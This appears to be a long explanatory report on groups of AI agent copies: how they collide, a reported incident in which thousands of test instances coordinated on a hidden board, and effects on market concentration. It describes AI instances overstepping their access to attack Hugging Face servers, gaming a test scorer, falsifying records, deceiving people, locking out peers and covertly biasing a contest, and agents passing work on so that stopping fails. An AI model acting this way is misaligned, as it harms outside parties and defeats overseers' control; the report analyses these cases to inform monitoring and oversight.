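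Agents working in sequence use hardly more resources than agents working at the same time, but the second agent has to wait, and it can erase the first one's work. The second agent did so in 23% of handoffs on contradictory pairs. Showing agents the history of earlier edits made erasure more common. An agent that saw the history often judged the other agent's edits against its own task and replaced them as failed attempts, whereas an agent without it sometimes treated the existing code as part of the program and extended it.

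These experiments used only two agents and tasks chosen because they required coordination, so they measure how well agents handle a collision once it arises. They suggest that an owner should give agents the necessary information before they start. Muku (2026) tested this in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, using a case much like the refund example. One agent changed an amount from dollars to cents, and another used that amount to calculate a total. Without coordination, Claude Opus 4.8 failed in all 15 runs. A vague warning that a teammate might be editing the code made no difference. With a plan that gave the second agent the new format in advance and merged the first agent's change first, all 15 runs succeeded. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in three of five runs with the plan. Because the plan gave the second agent exactly the information it needed, the result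 doesn't show how much the merge order contributed.

#### Avoiding conflict by working alone

Agents can also avoid conflicts by sharing hardly any code, as Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview did in Anthropic's game-building runs. Anthropic measured this with a code-sharing score, which is the average share of each of an agent's files that other agents wrote, with more weight given to files where the agent wrote more. Both models scored low, while Sonnet 5 scored relatively high.

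Anthropic also tried telling the agents which teams to form, and telling one agent to act as chief executive and assign work to the rest. Neither made much difference, although separate roles had helped Cursor a great deal. One possible reason is that Cursor changed what each agent could see and whom it reported to, while Anthropic changed only the prompt.

Working in separate files reduces textual conflicts but doesn't prevent semantic ones, as the refund example shows. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* found that coding agents with subagents split programs into more files and shorter functions than single agents did. This helped on some long jobs, but it could also break the program where the parts depended on each other. Across a random selection of programs, subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times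 the cost. On hard tasks, the benefit shrank with newer models because single agents had become better at checking their own work.

### Using up a shared resource

Instances can get in each other's way even when their tasks are unrelated. In another experiment, Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that each sent the system 30 requests a second to take their jobs. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests. It doesn't take many agents to produce this much traffic, since 22 such programs would send about 2.4 million requests in an hour.

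An instance that asks for a place more often than the others is more likely to get the next free one. If all of them ask 30 times a second, none has an advantage, and the requests take up capacity that could have gone to the jobs. Identical copies tend to start doing this together, so requests may jump without a gradual rise that would warn the owner.

This is the externality described earlier, because each instance considers only its own job while their owner bears every delay. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules, but notes that its success would depend on their instructions and on how readily the model cooperates. A limit built into the queue is safer because it works whether or not the agents cooperate. The system could allow each instance one request a minute, or notify instances when a place becomes free so they have no reason to keep asking.

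Cursor had a similar problem with ordinary hardware when it ran several hundred agents on one large machine. After it limited their memory use, the disk became the bottleneck, because hundreds of agents were compiling the same project at once, reading and writing many gigabytes a second. Common programming tools also lock files while they work, which hardly matters to one programmer but delays hundreds of agents.

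Giving each agent its own machine would have solved this, but at extra cost. Cursor found that changing the project also helped. In a later run, agents split the browser into many self-contained packages, spent far less time waiting for the code to compile, and worked several times as fast. Cursor eventually wrote its own version-control system, which has handled peaks of about 1,000 commits a second.

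### Orders that can't all be carried out

The contradictory tasks in Mediratta and colleagues' study had a joint solution, but in an Anthropic experiment only one of three instances could succeed, because each had to rewrite the same program in a different language. Each instance had its own machine and access to a fourth, where the program ran. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time.

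With every model, the instances took each other for saboteurs, as described earlier, and used increasingly aggressive methods. They disabled each other's accounts, repeatedly shut down each other's programs and disguised their own software.

Anthropic sorted the runs by how the conflict ended. It counted a run as settled by force if one instance locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if the instances all agreed to stop or found another way to decide. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled the conflict within two hours.

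In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 that ended in a truce, one instance had first locked the others out and later restored their access. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks aren't necessarily better at coordinating, and that they can use force sooner.

Ending the conflict doesn't always serve the owner either. In many of the successful runs, the instances cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked a person to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, however, they held a contest to see which language made the program perform best. The instance working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and tried to hide its reason for choosing them. The other two accepted defeat and abandoned their users' instructions. This settled the dispute without damage to the program, but nobody had authorised the instances to choose its language.

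Many instances with a single goal can rewrite a program without getting in each other's way. The Decoder article *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that 64 instances of an early version of Claude Fable 5 did most of the work of moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. They wrote more than a million lines in 11 days for about $165,000.

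### What an owner can settle beforehand

An owner could have prevented the three-language conflict by choosing a language. When separate departments give the orders, it is hard to notice that a choice is needed. Mediratta and colleagues doubt that one central agent could collect the requests of thousands of developers. A more modest option is a register where every instance must enter what it is about to change. The system should refuse the edit until the instance has checked the register, since agents that decide for themselves when to check messages often do so too late. The owner also has to say which task takes priority when two entries clash, because otherwise the instances will know about the conflict but have no authority to resolve it.

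Assigning files to instances works if the instances respect the assignment. In Muku's small test, none of five agents edited a file it had been told to leave alone. But people had listed in advance which files each task would need, and in a large project they may not know which files to list. Subramanian and colleagues simulated a system that predicts which tasks will touch the same files and delays some of them. In a replay of past work on 97 projects, it typically avoided about 92% of the overlaps but made the work take 65% longer. Running the tasks one at a time avoided all the overlaps but made the work take 167% longer.

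One instance or person also has to be responsible for each decision that affects several files. In the shop example, this owner would decide whether order_total returns dollars or cents and tell everyone whose code uses it. The owner could then merge that change first and run the refund tests on the combined code. Such responsibilities shouldn't be too rigid. Cursor found that agents avoided changing core code even when it needed changing, so Cursor let them make focused changes outside their own area if they left a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old design then failed to compile, and the agents responsible for it found the comment and updated their work.

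The owner can tell each instance to stop and ask a person if its changes keep disappearing, if its instructions conflict with another instance's, or if it would have to shut down a program it didn't start. An instruction to ask when in doubt is too vague, because an instance that has already concluded it is under attack may not be in doubt. The owner can also withhold the permissions that let one instance lock out another, which limits the damage if an instance doesn't ask. Answering questions from 50 copies could take up much of an engineer's day, but copies in the same conflict will often ask the same question, so the engineer can send them all one answer.

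## When copies coordinate without permission

In the projects described so far, owners wanted their copies to work together and often struggled to make them do it. In July 2026, however, OpenAI started tens of thousands of instances that were supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a common message board, and about 700 went on to attack another company. This was unsanctioned coordination, meaning cooperation that the owner neither asked for nor permitted.

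The instances were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a program by using a particular flaw. Each instance had its own task and its own isolated computer, but they all fetched software from one shared service. After hours without progress, one instance noticed that it could use the service to leave notes, and on the evening of July 8 it asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 instances had posted more than 1,100 messages. By the end of July 13, the total had passed 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

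Within hours, the instances had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. They didn't submit those answers, because they had read the paper describing the test and believed that a scorer would also read their records and fail anyone who had cheated. OpenAI used no such check, so they could have passed immediately, but hundreds of instances spent days looking for a way to fool one. They looked for clues about it on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they hoped to find records of earlier test runs.

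To get there, the instances circumvented safeguards at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the instances ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the instances involved ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

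### An organisation in four days

About ten hours after the board opened, an instance with the same task as the board's founder introduced itself. It had a much larger budget, so the founder sent it a file of findings and let it take over. It saw too much duplicated effort and began delegating. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 instances that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. Other instances led the attack on Hugging Face, in which the coordinator played a smaller part.

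Instances with the same task formed teams with what they called their "exact duplicates" and shared notes. Being copies seems to have helped them communicate. Many messages were so short and cryptic that they should have needed more explanation, but other instances usually understood them immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the instances had enough shared context because they ran on the same or similar models and worked on similar tasks.

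The instances also made rules for the tools and files they shared. They used HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a proposed action, and some files had an owner, the only instance allowed to change them. In one team, a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to break the ownership rule. It looked up how another instance had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later came back and thanked the teammate.

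Other cases went worse. One instance announced a riskier action and allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, too short for anyone to reply. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. On July 13, after one instance accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who wrote them. By the end of that day, 19 instances had sent 429 signed messages, although at least one recipient seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

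Most unusually, some instances put their own task at risk for the group. Some experiments could end the run of the instance that tried them, so the coordinator appointed recruiters to find instances with little budget left. One recruit promised to take part, then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter urged it to keep its word, arguing that it had already spoiled its own chances and that the result would save hundreds of others. The recruit seems to have given in. In an earlier experiment, a volunteer announced what it was about to try and was not heard from again. The others warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

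Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached some milestones that a single instance would not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. But the group never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period they studied, and they couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

### The limits of the outside investigation

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could study, agreed seven questions with them, and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They could not run the research model that did most of the damage. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or anything after July 13.

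Their evidence improved between visits, from about 285 transcripts containing only about 30% of the relevant activity to a final set of about 1,300 containing a little over 90%. Roughly 7% of the final transcripts included entries that the instances had falsified. All the falsifications they found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

Three people could not read that much text in six days, so they had instances of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, although it was one of the two models under investigation. The model made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the instance whose transcript it was reading. The counts of messages and participants are therefore more reliable than the findings about the instances' goals, which depend on one model's interpretation of another's reasoning.

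### Impossible tasks and rewards for cheating

Some ExploitGym tasks can't be done as intended because the flaw the instance has to use doesn't let it into the program. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that instances discussed on the board, so a task in this group was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task outside it. Instances that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

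Being given an impossible task wasn't enough by itself to make an instance use the board. If OpenAI started at least 20,000 instances and spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 or more were given a task that no model had solved. Only about 1,200 instances used the board, so most of those with an unsolved task never did.

Training may have taught the model to cheat when it got stuck. OpenAI reviewed the model's reasoning from training and found cases in which cheating had been rewarded. In one, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original anyway, copied it and received full credit, which made similar behaviour more likely. This kind of cheating became more common as training went on, as did probing systems outside the task.

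That is good evidence that the habits existed before July, but not that they caused the attack. To find out whether they did, OpenAI would have to train a similar model without the faulty rewards and give it the same test, and it doesn't report having done so.

### Training to work as a subagent

OpenAI believes that training its models to work with subagents through an official messaging tool taught them more generally that cooperating with other agents is useful. In rare cases during training, instances without the tool left notes for each other in any shared place they could find, and training then reinforced the habit. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as passing on data that the other instance wasn't supposed to have, rose sharply.

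The research model was partly trained while an earlier message board was running on the same shared service, so it may have learned to use that board rather than to cooperate in general.

Subagent training could also explain why instances took orders from strangers, since a request on the board can look much like an assignment from an orchestrator. A researcher suggested a link of this kind to Wijk and colleagues, but they had no mandate to test it. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, considers the question important because the behavior would be less worrying as a side effect of one kind of training than as a general strategy that models discover whenever training rewards success.

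There is better evidence about a different kind of training. After Anthropic trained Claude to run businesses and resist hostile agents, Claude lied to and threatened its rivals in a simulated market. According to Anderson, this behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8. A similar comparison for subagent training would settle much of the question.

### Following the others

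Wijk and colleagues had their analysis agents look for the reasons 100 instances gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An instance could give more than one reason.

| Reason | Instances out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other test runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
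| An assignment from another instance, or division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other instances or the group | 21 |

By this count, most instances joined because they thought the attack would help them pass, and only a minority mentioned orders or loyalty. The investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail.

The instances' actions suggest that the group mattered more than that. Early on July 11, about 20% of the instances on the board were taking part in activity against Hugging Face. Then one of them posted a technique that worked, and within hours the share rose above 90%. Many knew that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One instance noted that the attack was out of scope, that its task was impossible and that its peers were attacking anyway, and concluded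 that it should continue. Similarly, the debating copies described earlier gave up correct answers when most of the others disagreed.

Deference sometimes made an instance more careful. One considered emailing a real person to ask for access to a private dataset and asked the board for permission. Another vetoed the idea as manipulation of an outsider, and the first instance dropped it. Wijk and colleagues also found one instance that recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. But they found none that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered doing so. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, others saw no way to do it, and a few reported their concerns to the board instead.

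### What OpenAI noticed, and when

OpenAI had seen signs of the behaviour more than six weeks before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an instance using a message board, and others reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no stop |
| June 27 | An alert led to an ExploitGym run whose instances were using a board | On-call staff advised that the run could continue |
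| July 4–5 | Heavy traffic from instances brought down the shared service, and responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the flaw it knew of, and resumed the tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems | OpenAI stopped the runs, and the next day connected them to the attack |

By July 19 the attack had been over for six days. Many of the instances, including the main coordinators, had stopped running early on July 12, and the investigators couldn't establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13 and announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

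The early signs didn't lead to a stop, partly because responders treated them as infrastructure faults. Rebuilding the service in July wiped the old message board and closed one way in, but the instances still had the same model, the same impossible tasks and another shared service. They had a new board about a day after the tests resumed. OpenAI says the incident-response leaders didn't know about the old board or how much the messages mattered. The company monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents more closely than that of models in research tests, and neither its safety nor its security teams were clearly responsible for behaviour like this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, even after the attack the company at first understood the incident mainly as a security problem.

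In early June, the volunteer moderator of a German programming wiki began to find strange posts. Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki* describes how agents used the site as a bulletin board to discuss ways to cheat in tests. At one stage the moderator was deleting about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. About half of the messages carried names that suggested a link to OpenAI. This is weaker evidence than a transcript, but the behaviour is much the same.

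OpenAI says it had shut down the research model and its relatives by July 23, apart from one version that it found and stopped six days later. It is now extending its monitoring of models' reasoning to all work in which a model has tools. Staff should hear of a worrying case within 30 minutes, and if they can't establish within another 30 that it is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. Unauthorised coordination between instances will be one trigger for escalation. OpenAI believes this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, which is plausible, but it already knew what to look for when it reached that conclusion. The company also delayed its next model, Astra, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company.

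#### Safeguards that were switched off

OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards for these tests to measure the most the models could do. The models ran without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, without the standing instructions that tell customers' agents to stay within bounds, and without a second model to review risky actions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the software and instructions that customers get.

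The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often customers' agents would do the same. Even after a hundredfold reduction, an owner who starts tens of thousands of instances can expect some to misbehave if the original rate was high. OpenAI also measured this tendency in tests of the models' behaviour, not in a new group of 1,200 instances with a message board.

### A second case, with a different model

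Later in July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a smaller case of coordination in its own hacking tests. It ran one challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of those runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

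AISI was testing the agents separately, but one of them left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse accounts and materials it had left there, and later agents found and used them. AISI noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

The case involved another company's model and a different owner, so unsanctioned coordination isn't limited to one research model at OpenAI. It also suggests that impossible tasks aren't the whole explanation. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules, but in others it broke the rules even though it had everything it needed to succeed without breaking them.

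AISI had also switched off the developers' hacking filters and given the agents open internet access without telling them not to deceive people. It doesn't yet know when the agents realised they were dealing with the real world. The agents also coordinated far more loosely than those at OpenAI, since they left things for each other but didn't form an organisation.

### Why safe members don't guarantee a safe group

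A group of copies can do things that none of its members would or could do alone, so an owner can't avoid these problems just by testing one instance thoroughly and then copying it. Anderson notes that Hammond and colleagues warned of "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual" in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). Anderson's clearest example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group used Claude to divide the work into parts that looked harmless, and other instances of Claude carried them out, so no instance saw an openly harmful request that it could have refused.

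Corrigibility, or accepting correction from people, can fail in the same way. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents which are each corrigible can be incorrigible as a group. This might happen if every instance stops when a person tells it to, but first hands its unfinished work to another instance, as a conscientious employee might. A person who stopped them one at a time would meet no resistance, but the project would never end. In the OpenAI incident, the board's founder handed its work to a successor in this way, although it did so because its budget was running out, not because anyone had told it to stop.

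Earlier theory offers only partial help. A long-standing idea holds that an agent will accept supervision if it is unsure what people want. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, extended this idea to a game between two agents that can each ask a human for supervision at any point. For the case where one agent is an adversary, they also worked out what the other must believe about the game and the human's rationality to remain corrigible. An agent's willingness to accept correction therefore depends partly on the other agents it interacts with, and testing it alone can't measure that effect.

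A group can also make its members behave better, as it did for the instance that dropped its plan to email a stranger. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as an open question when systems of several agents are more or less reliable than their parts. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) notes that the usual techniques for constraining agents act on a single agent or a single turn. An owner who has tested one copy still has to test the group separately.

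### Did the behaviour spread, or did cheats find each other?

Anderson argues that the board made the instances behave worse because they justified their actions by what their peers were doing, which spread the behaviour. If so, one bad instance could spread bad behaviour through a large population. Anderson also suspects that rogue groups will tend to become more ambitious, since an instance with a large goal has more reason to recruit others. The incident gives only mixed support for that, because the group at OpenAI kept to the modest aim of passing a test.

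Experiments so far are more reassuring. Anderson reports that Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied how misaligned ideas spread between agents and found the risk easy to limit for now. Anderson suggests this may be partly because it is hard to invent, for an experiment, an idea that would spread in a real group. Other researchers have studied influence through associations hidden in ordinary-looking text, which would be much harder to filter out.

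Anderson also raises the simpler possibility that the 1,200 were already inclined to cheat and needed little persuading, since an instance was unlikely to find the board unless it was looking for a way to cheat. The large share of unsolved tasks on the board fits this explanation, which would also account for why no instance reported the others. If so, the thousands of instances working honestly were in less danger than the 90% participation rate suggests.

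Selection can't explain everything, because breaking into another company is a much bigger step than cheating on a test, and most of the instances broke in only after others had shown them how. But the board gave them both a working technique and the knowledge that their peers were using it. Giving the technique to instances that know of no others, and counting how many use it, would show how much the peers themselves mattered. Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators report such a test.

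## Whether cheap copying concentrates markets

An owner whose copies work together as intended could gain a lead over competitors with fewer copies. Markets might then become more concentrated, with the largest firms taking a bigger share of sales. But small firms can start copies of the same agents, and some work gains little from extra copies.

Cheap copying may also affect concentration differently in the market for models and computing, where companies such as OpenAI and Nvidia sell, and in markets where owners use agents to sell something else, such as insurance or legal advice. If a single provider rented cheap instances to everyone, it would have a monopoly, but thousands of small law firms might do better than ever.

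### The best worker in every post

An insurer's best claims handler can deal with only so many claims a day. If the insurer turns that person's judgement into instructions for an agent, copies of the agent can deal with every claim. Suppose writing and testing the instructions costs $100,000 a year and better decisions save $5 per claim. An insurer with 100,000 claims a year would gain $400,000, while one with 10,000 would lose $50,000. This favours the larger firm because the instructions cost the same however many claims the copies handle.

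The small insurer can catch up if somebody else builds the agent and rents it out. At $2 per claim, the insurer would gain $30,000 a year. Small firms already rent general models this way. They can't rent a competitor's private records or refined instructions, so large firms will probably keep more of their lead in work that depends on those.

Copies may also change how much a firm does for itself. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because using a market has costs. A company that buys legal work has to find a lawyer, agree on a price and check the result. A firm therefore grows until organising one more task inside costs as much as buying it outside. An orchestrator that can direct hundreds of subagents makes work cheaper to organise inside the firm, which lets firms grow. But agents can also find suppliers, compare offers and draft contracts,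 which makes it cheaper to buy work outside. Coase noted that most inventions affect both costs, and that firms may become larger or smaller depending on which falls more. A firm could also increase its sales while employing fewer people, since renting instances is a way of buying work from outside.

### Two rivals with the same model

Suppose two firms use the same model and instructions, but one can run 100 instances and the other only ten. One client offers them 1,000 separate contracts to review, each taking one instance an hour. Another offers a ten-hour job in which eight hours of work must happen in sequence and the other two can be split among any number of instances.

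| Job | Time with 10 instances | Time with 100 instances |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate contracts | 100 hours | 10 hours |
| One job that is mostly serial | 8 hours 12 minutes | 8 hours 1 minute |

If the first client needs the contracts back tomorrow, only the larger firm can take the work. Amdahl's law implies that it would finish the serial job 11 minutes sooner, a lead that will rarely decide a sale. It could use its spare copies to attempt the job several times and pick the best result, but copies that share a model tend to make the same mistakes.

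Serial work protects the small firm on any one job but not in the market as a whole, because the larger firm can do serial jobs for a hundred clients at once and the smaller one for only ten.

Suppose a large firm runs 100 instances of an agent, a small firm runs 10, and each has to review a set of contracts that takes 1,000 instance-hours. Their computing bills are the same, but the large firm finishes in 10 hours and the small firm in 100. If the small firm could rent another 90 instances for 10 hours, it would finish just as soon at no extra cost. The tenfold difference in instances therefore matters most when a firm can't rent more at short notice.

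### The San Francisco Fed's model

*Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, models what happens as more firms adopt AI. In the model, firms differ in productivity, and each sells its own product. A firm can produce with ordinary labour alone or pay a fixed cost to adopt AI, which replaces some of that labour but needs workers with AI skills. More productive firms sell more and recover the fixed cost more easily, so all firms above a certain productivity level, and only those, adopt AI.

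Large firms in the model also have more power over prices. If q is a firm's output relative to the total, its customers' sensitivity to price is

e = σ × q^(−ε/σ)

and its markup, the ratio of price to cost, is e/(e − 1). With the paper's values of 7.21 for σ and 1.73 for ε, a firm with a q of 1 charges about 16% above cost, and a firm three times that size charges about 22%.

Firooz and colleagues took some of their model's parameter values from earlier research, assumed others, and chose the last five to make the model resemble the US economy. Their main targets came from a Census Bureau survey for November 2025 to January 2026, in which about 18% of businesses used AI and employed about 32% of workers. In the fitted model, 15.2% of firms use AI and employ 33.8% of workers. To set how readily firms in the model replace labour with AI, they compared a fivefold rise in the share of job advertisements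 asking for AI skills with a 43-fold fall in the relative price of GPUs.

They then made AI cheaper to produce and tracked the share of sales going to the top 10% of firms. It first rose and then fell, because cheaper AI has two effects. Large firms that already use AI use more of it and win customers from firms that don't. Meanwhile, some smaller firms begin to find AI worth its fixed cost and win customers back. The first effect is stronger until about 15% of firms have adopted AI, after which the second is stronger.

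Concentration rose and fell in the same way when the fixed cost of adoption was lowered instead. The first firms to respond were in the top 10%, and smaller ones followed. The pattern also held when firms could improve their AI with their own data, which might have given large firms a permanent lead. Since about 18% of US firms already use AI, Firooz and colleagues expect further adoption to reduce concentration.

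Less concentration wouldn't necessarily mean lower markups. As AI itself gets cheaper, firms that use it keep part of the saving as profit, so the average markup continues to rise. As the fixed cost of adopting AI falls, the average markup first rises, then falls as smaller firms with lower markups gain customers.

The exact turning point is less reliable than the rise and fall, because it depends on the assumed values and on what counts as using AI. Firooz and colleagues cite a survey of senior executives in four countries in which about 70% said their firms actively used it. The model also fixes the number of firms selling goods, so new firms can't enter and failing ones can't close. It assumes many small AI producers and lets firms buy as much AI as they want at the market price, so it can't show what happens when one provider dominates or capacity runs out.

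### What has happened to firms so far

Larger firms have been quicker to adopt AI. According to Census Bureau figures, the average business that uses AI has about twice as many employees as the average one that doesn't.

Firooz and colleagues tested whether this had concentrated sales by comparing industries in which the share of job advertisements asking for AI skills rose by different amounts. They measured concentration by the top firm's share of sales and by the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares. The table shows the changes associated with a one-standard-deviation larger rise in AI hiring.

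| | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Top firm's share of sales | +8.1 percentage points | +0.1 points |
| Herfindahl–Hirschman index | about +30% | about +1% |
| Average markup | about +5% | about +4% |

The later changes in concentration are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the estimates are precise enough that an effect as large as the earlier one is unlikely. But markups kept rising with AI hiring. Firooz and colleagues take this as a sign that cheaper AI has driven its spread more than cheaper adoption has.

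These are correlations, and they provide little evidence about copies of agents in particular. A firm that rents agents may never advertise for AI skills, so the measure can miss the small firms that copying might help. The sales data also come from Compustat, which covers mostly listed companies. Owners only began to run large groups of agents at the very end of the period.

The effect on concentration may also depend on the kind of technology. Firooz and colleagues cite Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes (2026), who found that cheaper computing, as after the launch of Amazon's cloud service, favoured large firms with plenty of data and raised concentration. Better ways of processing raw data, such as the design behind today's language models, helped smaller firms and lowered concentration. Agents bring both cheaper computing and better data processing.

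### Competition among providers

Opinions about competition among providers changed quickly in 2024. In April, Korinek and Vipra found in an early draft, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, that two companies' models were well ahead of the rest, and they expected a few companies to keep control of the best models. By November, when Korinek and Vipra (2024) published *Concentrating Intelligence*, 16 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in under 20 months, and many observers thought leading providers barely covered the cost of running their models.

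Korinek and Vipra still saw reasons why one or two companies might come to dominate the market, as happened with online platforms after years of losses. Training costs were rising so fast that a market of any given size could support fewer and fewer developers. Users also tend to stay with the product they know. But models mostly lack the network effects that platforms have, since a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else joins. And if demand grows faster than training costs, the market can support more developers.

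Open-weight models limit what a provider can charge, because owners can switch to them. Suppose an owner can do a job with an open model for $10 in computing, but then spends $8 repairing the result. A provider whose model produces results that need no repairs can charge at most $18. As open models improve, that limit falls towards the cost of computing. However, open weights do not limit the price of the computing itself.

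Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Developer | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
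| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Even OpenAI had less than three times as much computing as SpaceXAI, so none of these companies had a tenfold lead over another. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing. OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% between them but were growing faster than the rest. If companies with 20% of the world's AI computing quadrupled their amount each year while the world total tripled, their share would reach about 40% in two and a half years and 80% within five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration and notes that such growth may soon require more chips than the industry can build.

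Ownership of AI computing is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from such companies, some of which sell competing models. While preparing to go public, Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers were also its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, and could favour their own models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that sales through those companies made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reports that by October Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from them as they came to see it as a rival.

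Anthropic has reserved computing capacity far in advance. Muppidi and Huang, in *Future in motion*, put its commitments at $895 billion through 2045, most of which it can't cancel. Such contracts make it harder for a newcomer to find chips. But if prices fall, the newcomer can rent chips at the lower price while Anthropic keeps paying the price it agreed to.

### Who gets instances when chips run short

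If a supplier that runs out of chips raises its prices, a small firm with a valuable job can outbid a large firm that wants the chips for its least valuable job. Suppliers can also favour customers who will sign long contracts, which helps firms with cash and predictable needs. The firm in the earlier example that wanted 90 more instances for ten hours has no use for a three-year contract.

Both happened in the shortage of 2026. Late in 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave raised prices by more than 20% and began asking smaller customers to commit for at least three years instead of one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year. Suppliers wanted larger down payments, and some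 start-ups turned to providers with poor security. Large companies had to ration too. Google took computing power it had promised to the researcher Noam Shazeer and gave it to another project, less than two years after paying $2.7 billion to bring him back. He soon left for OpenAI.

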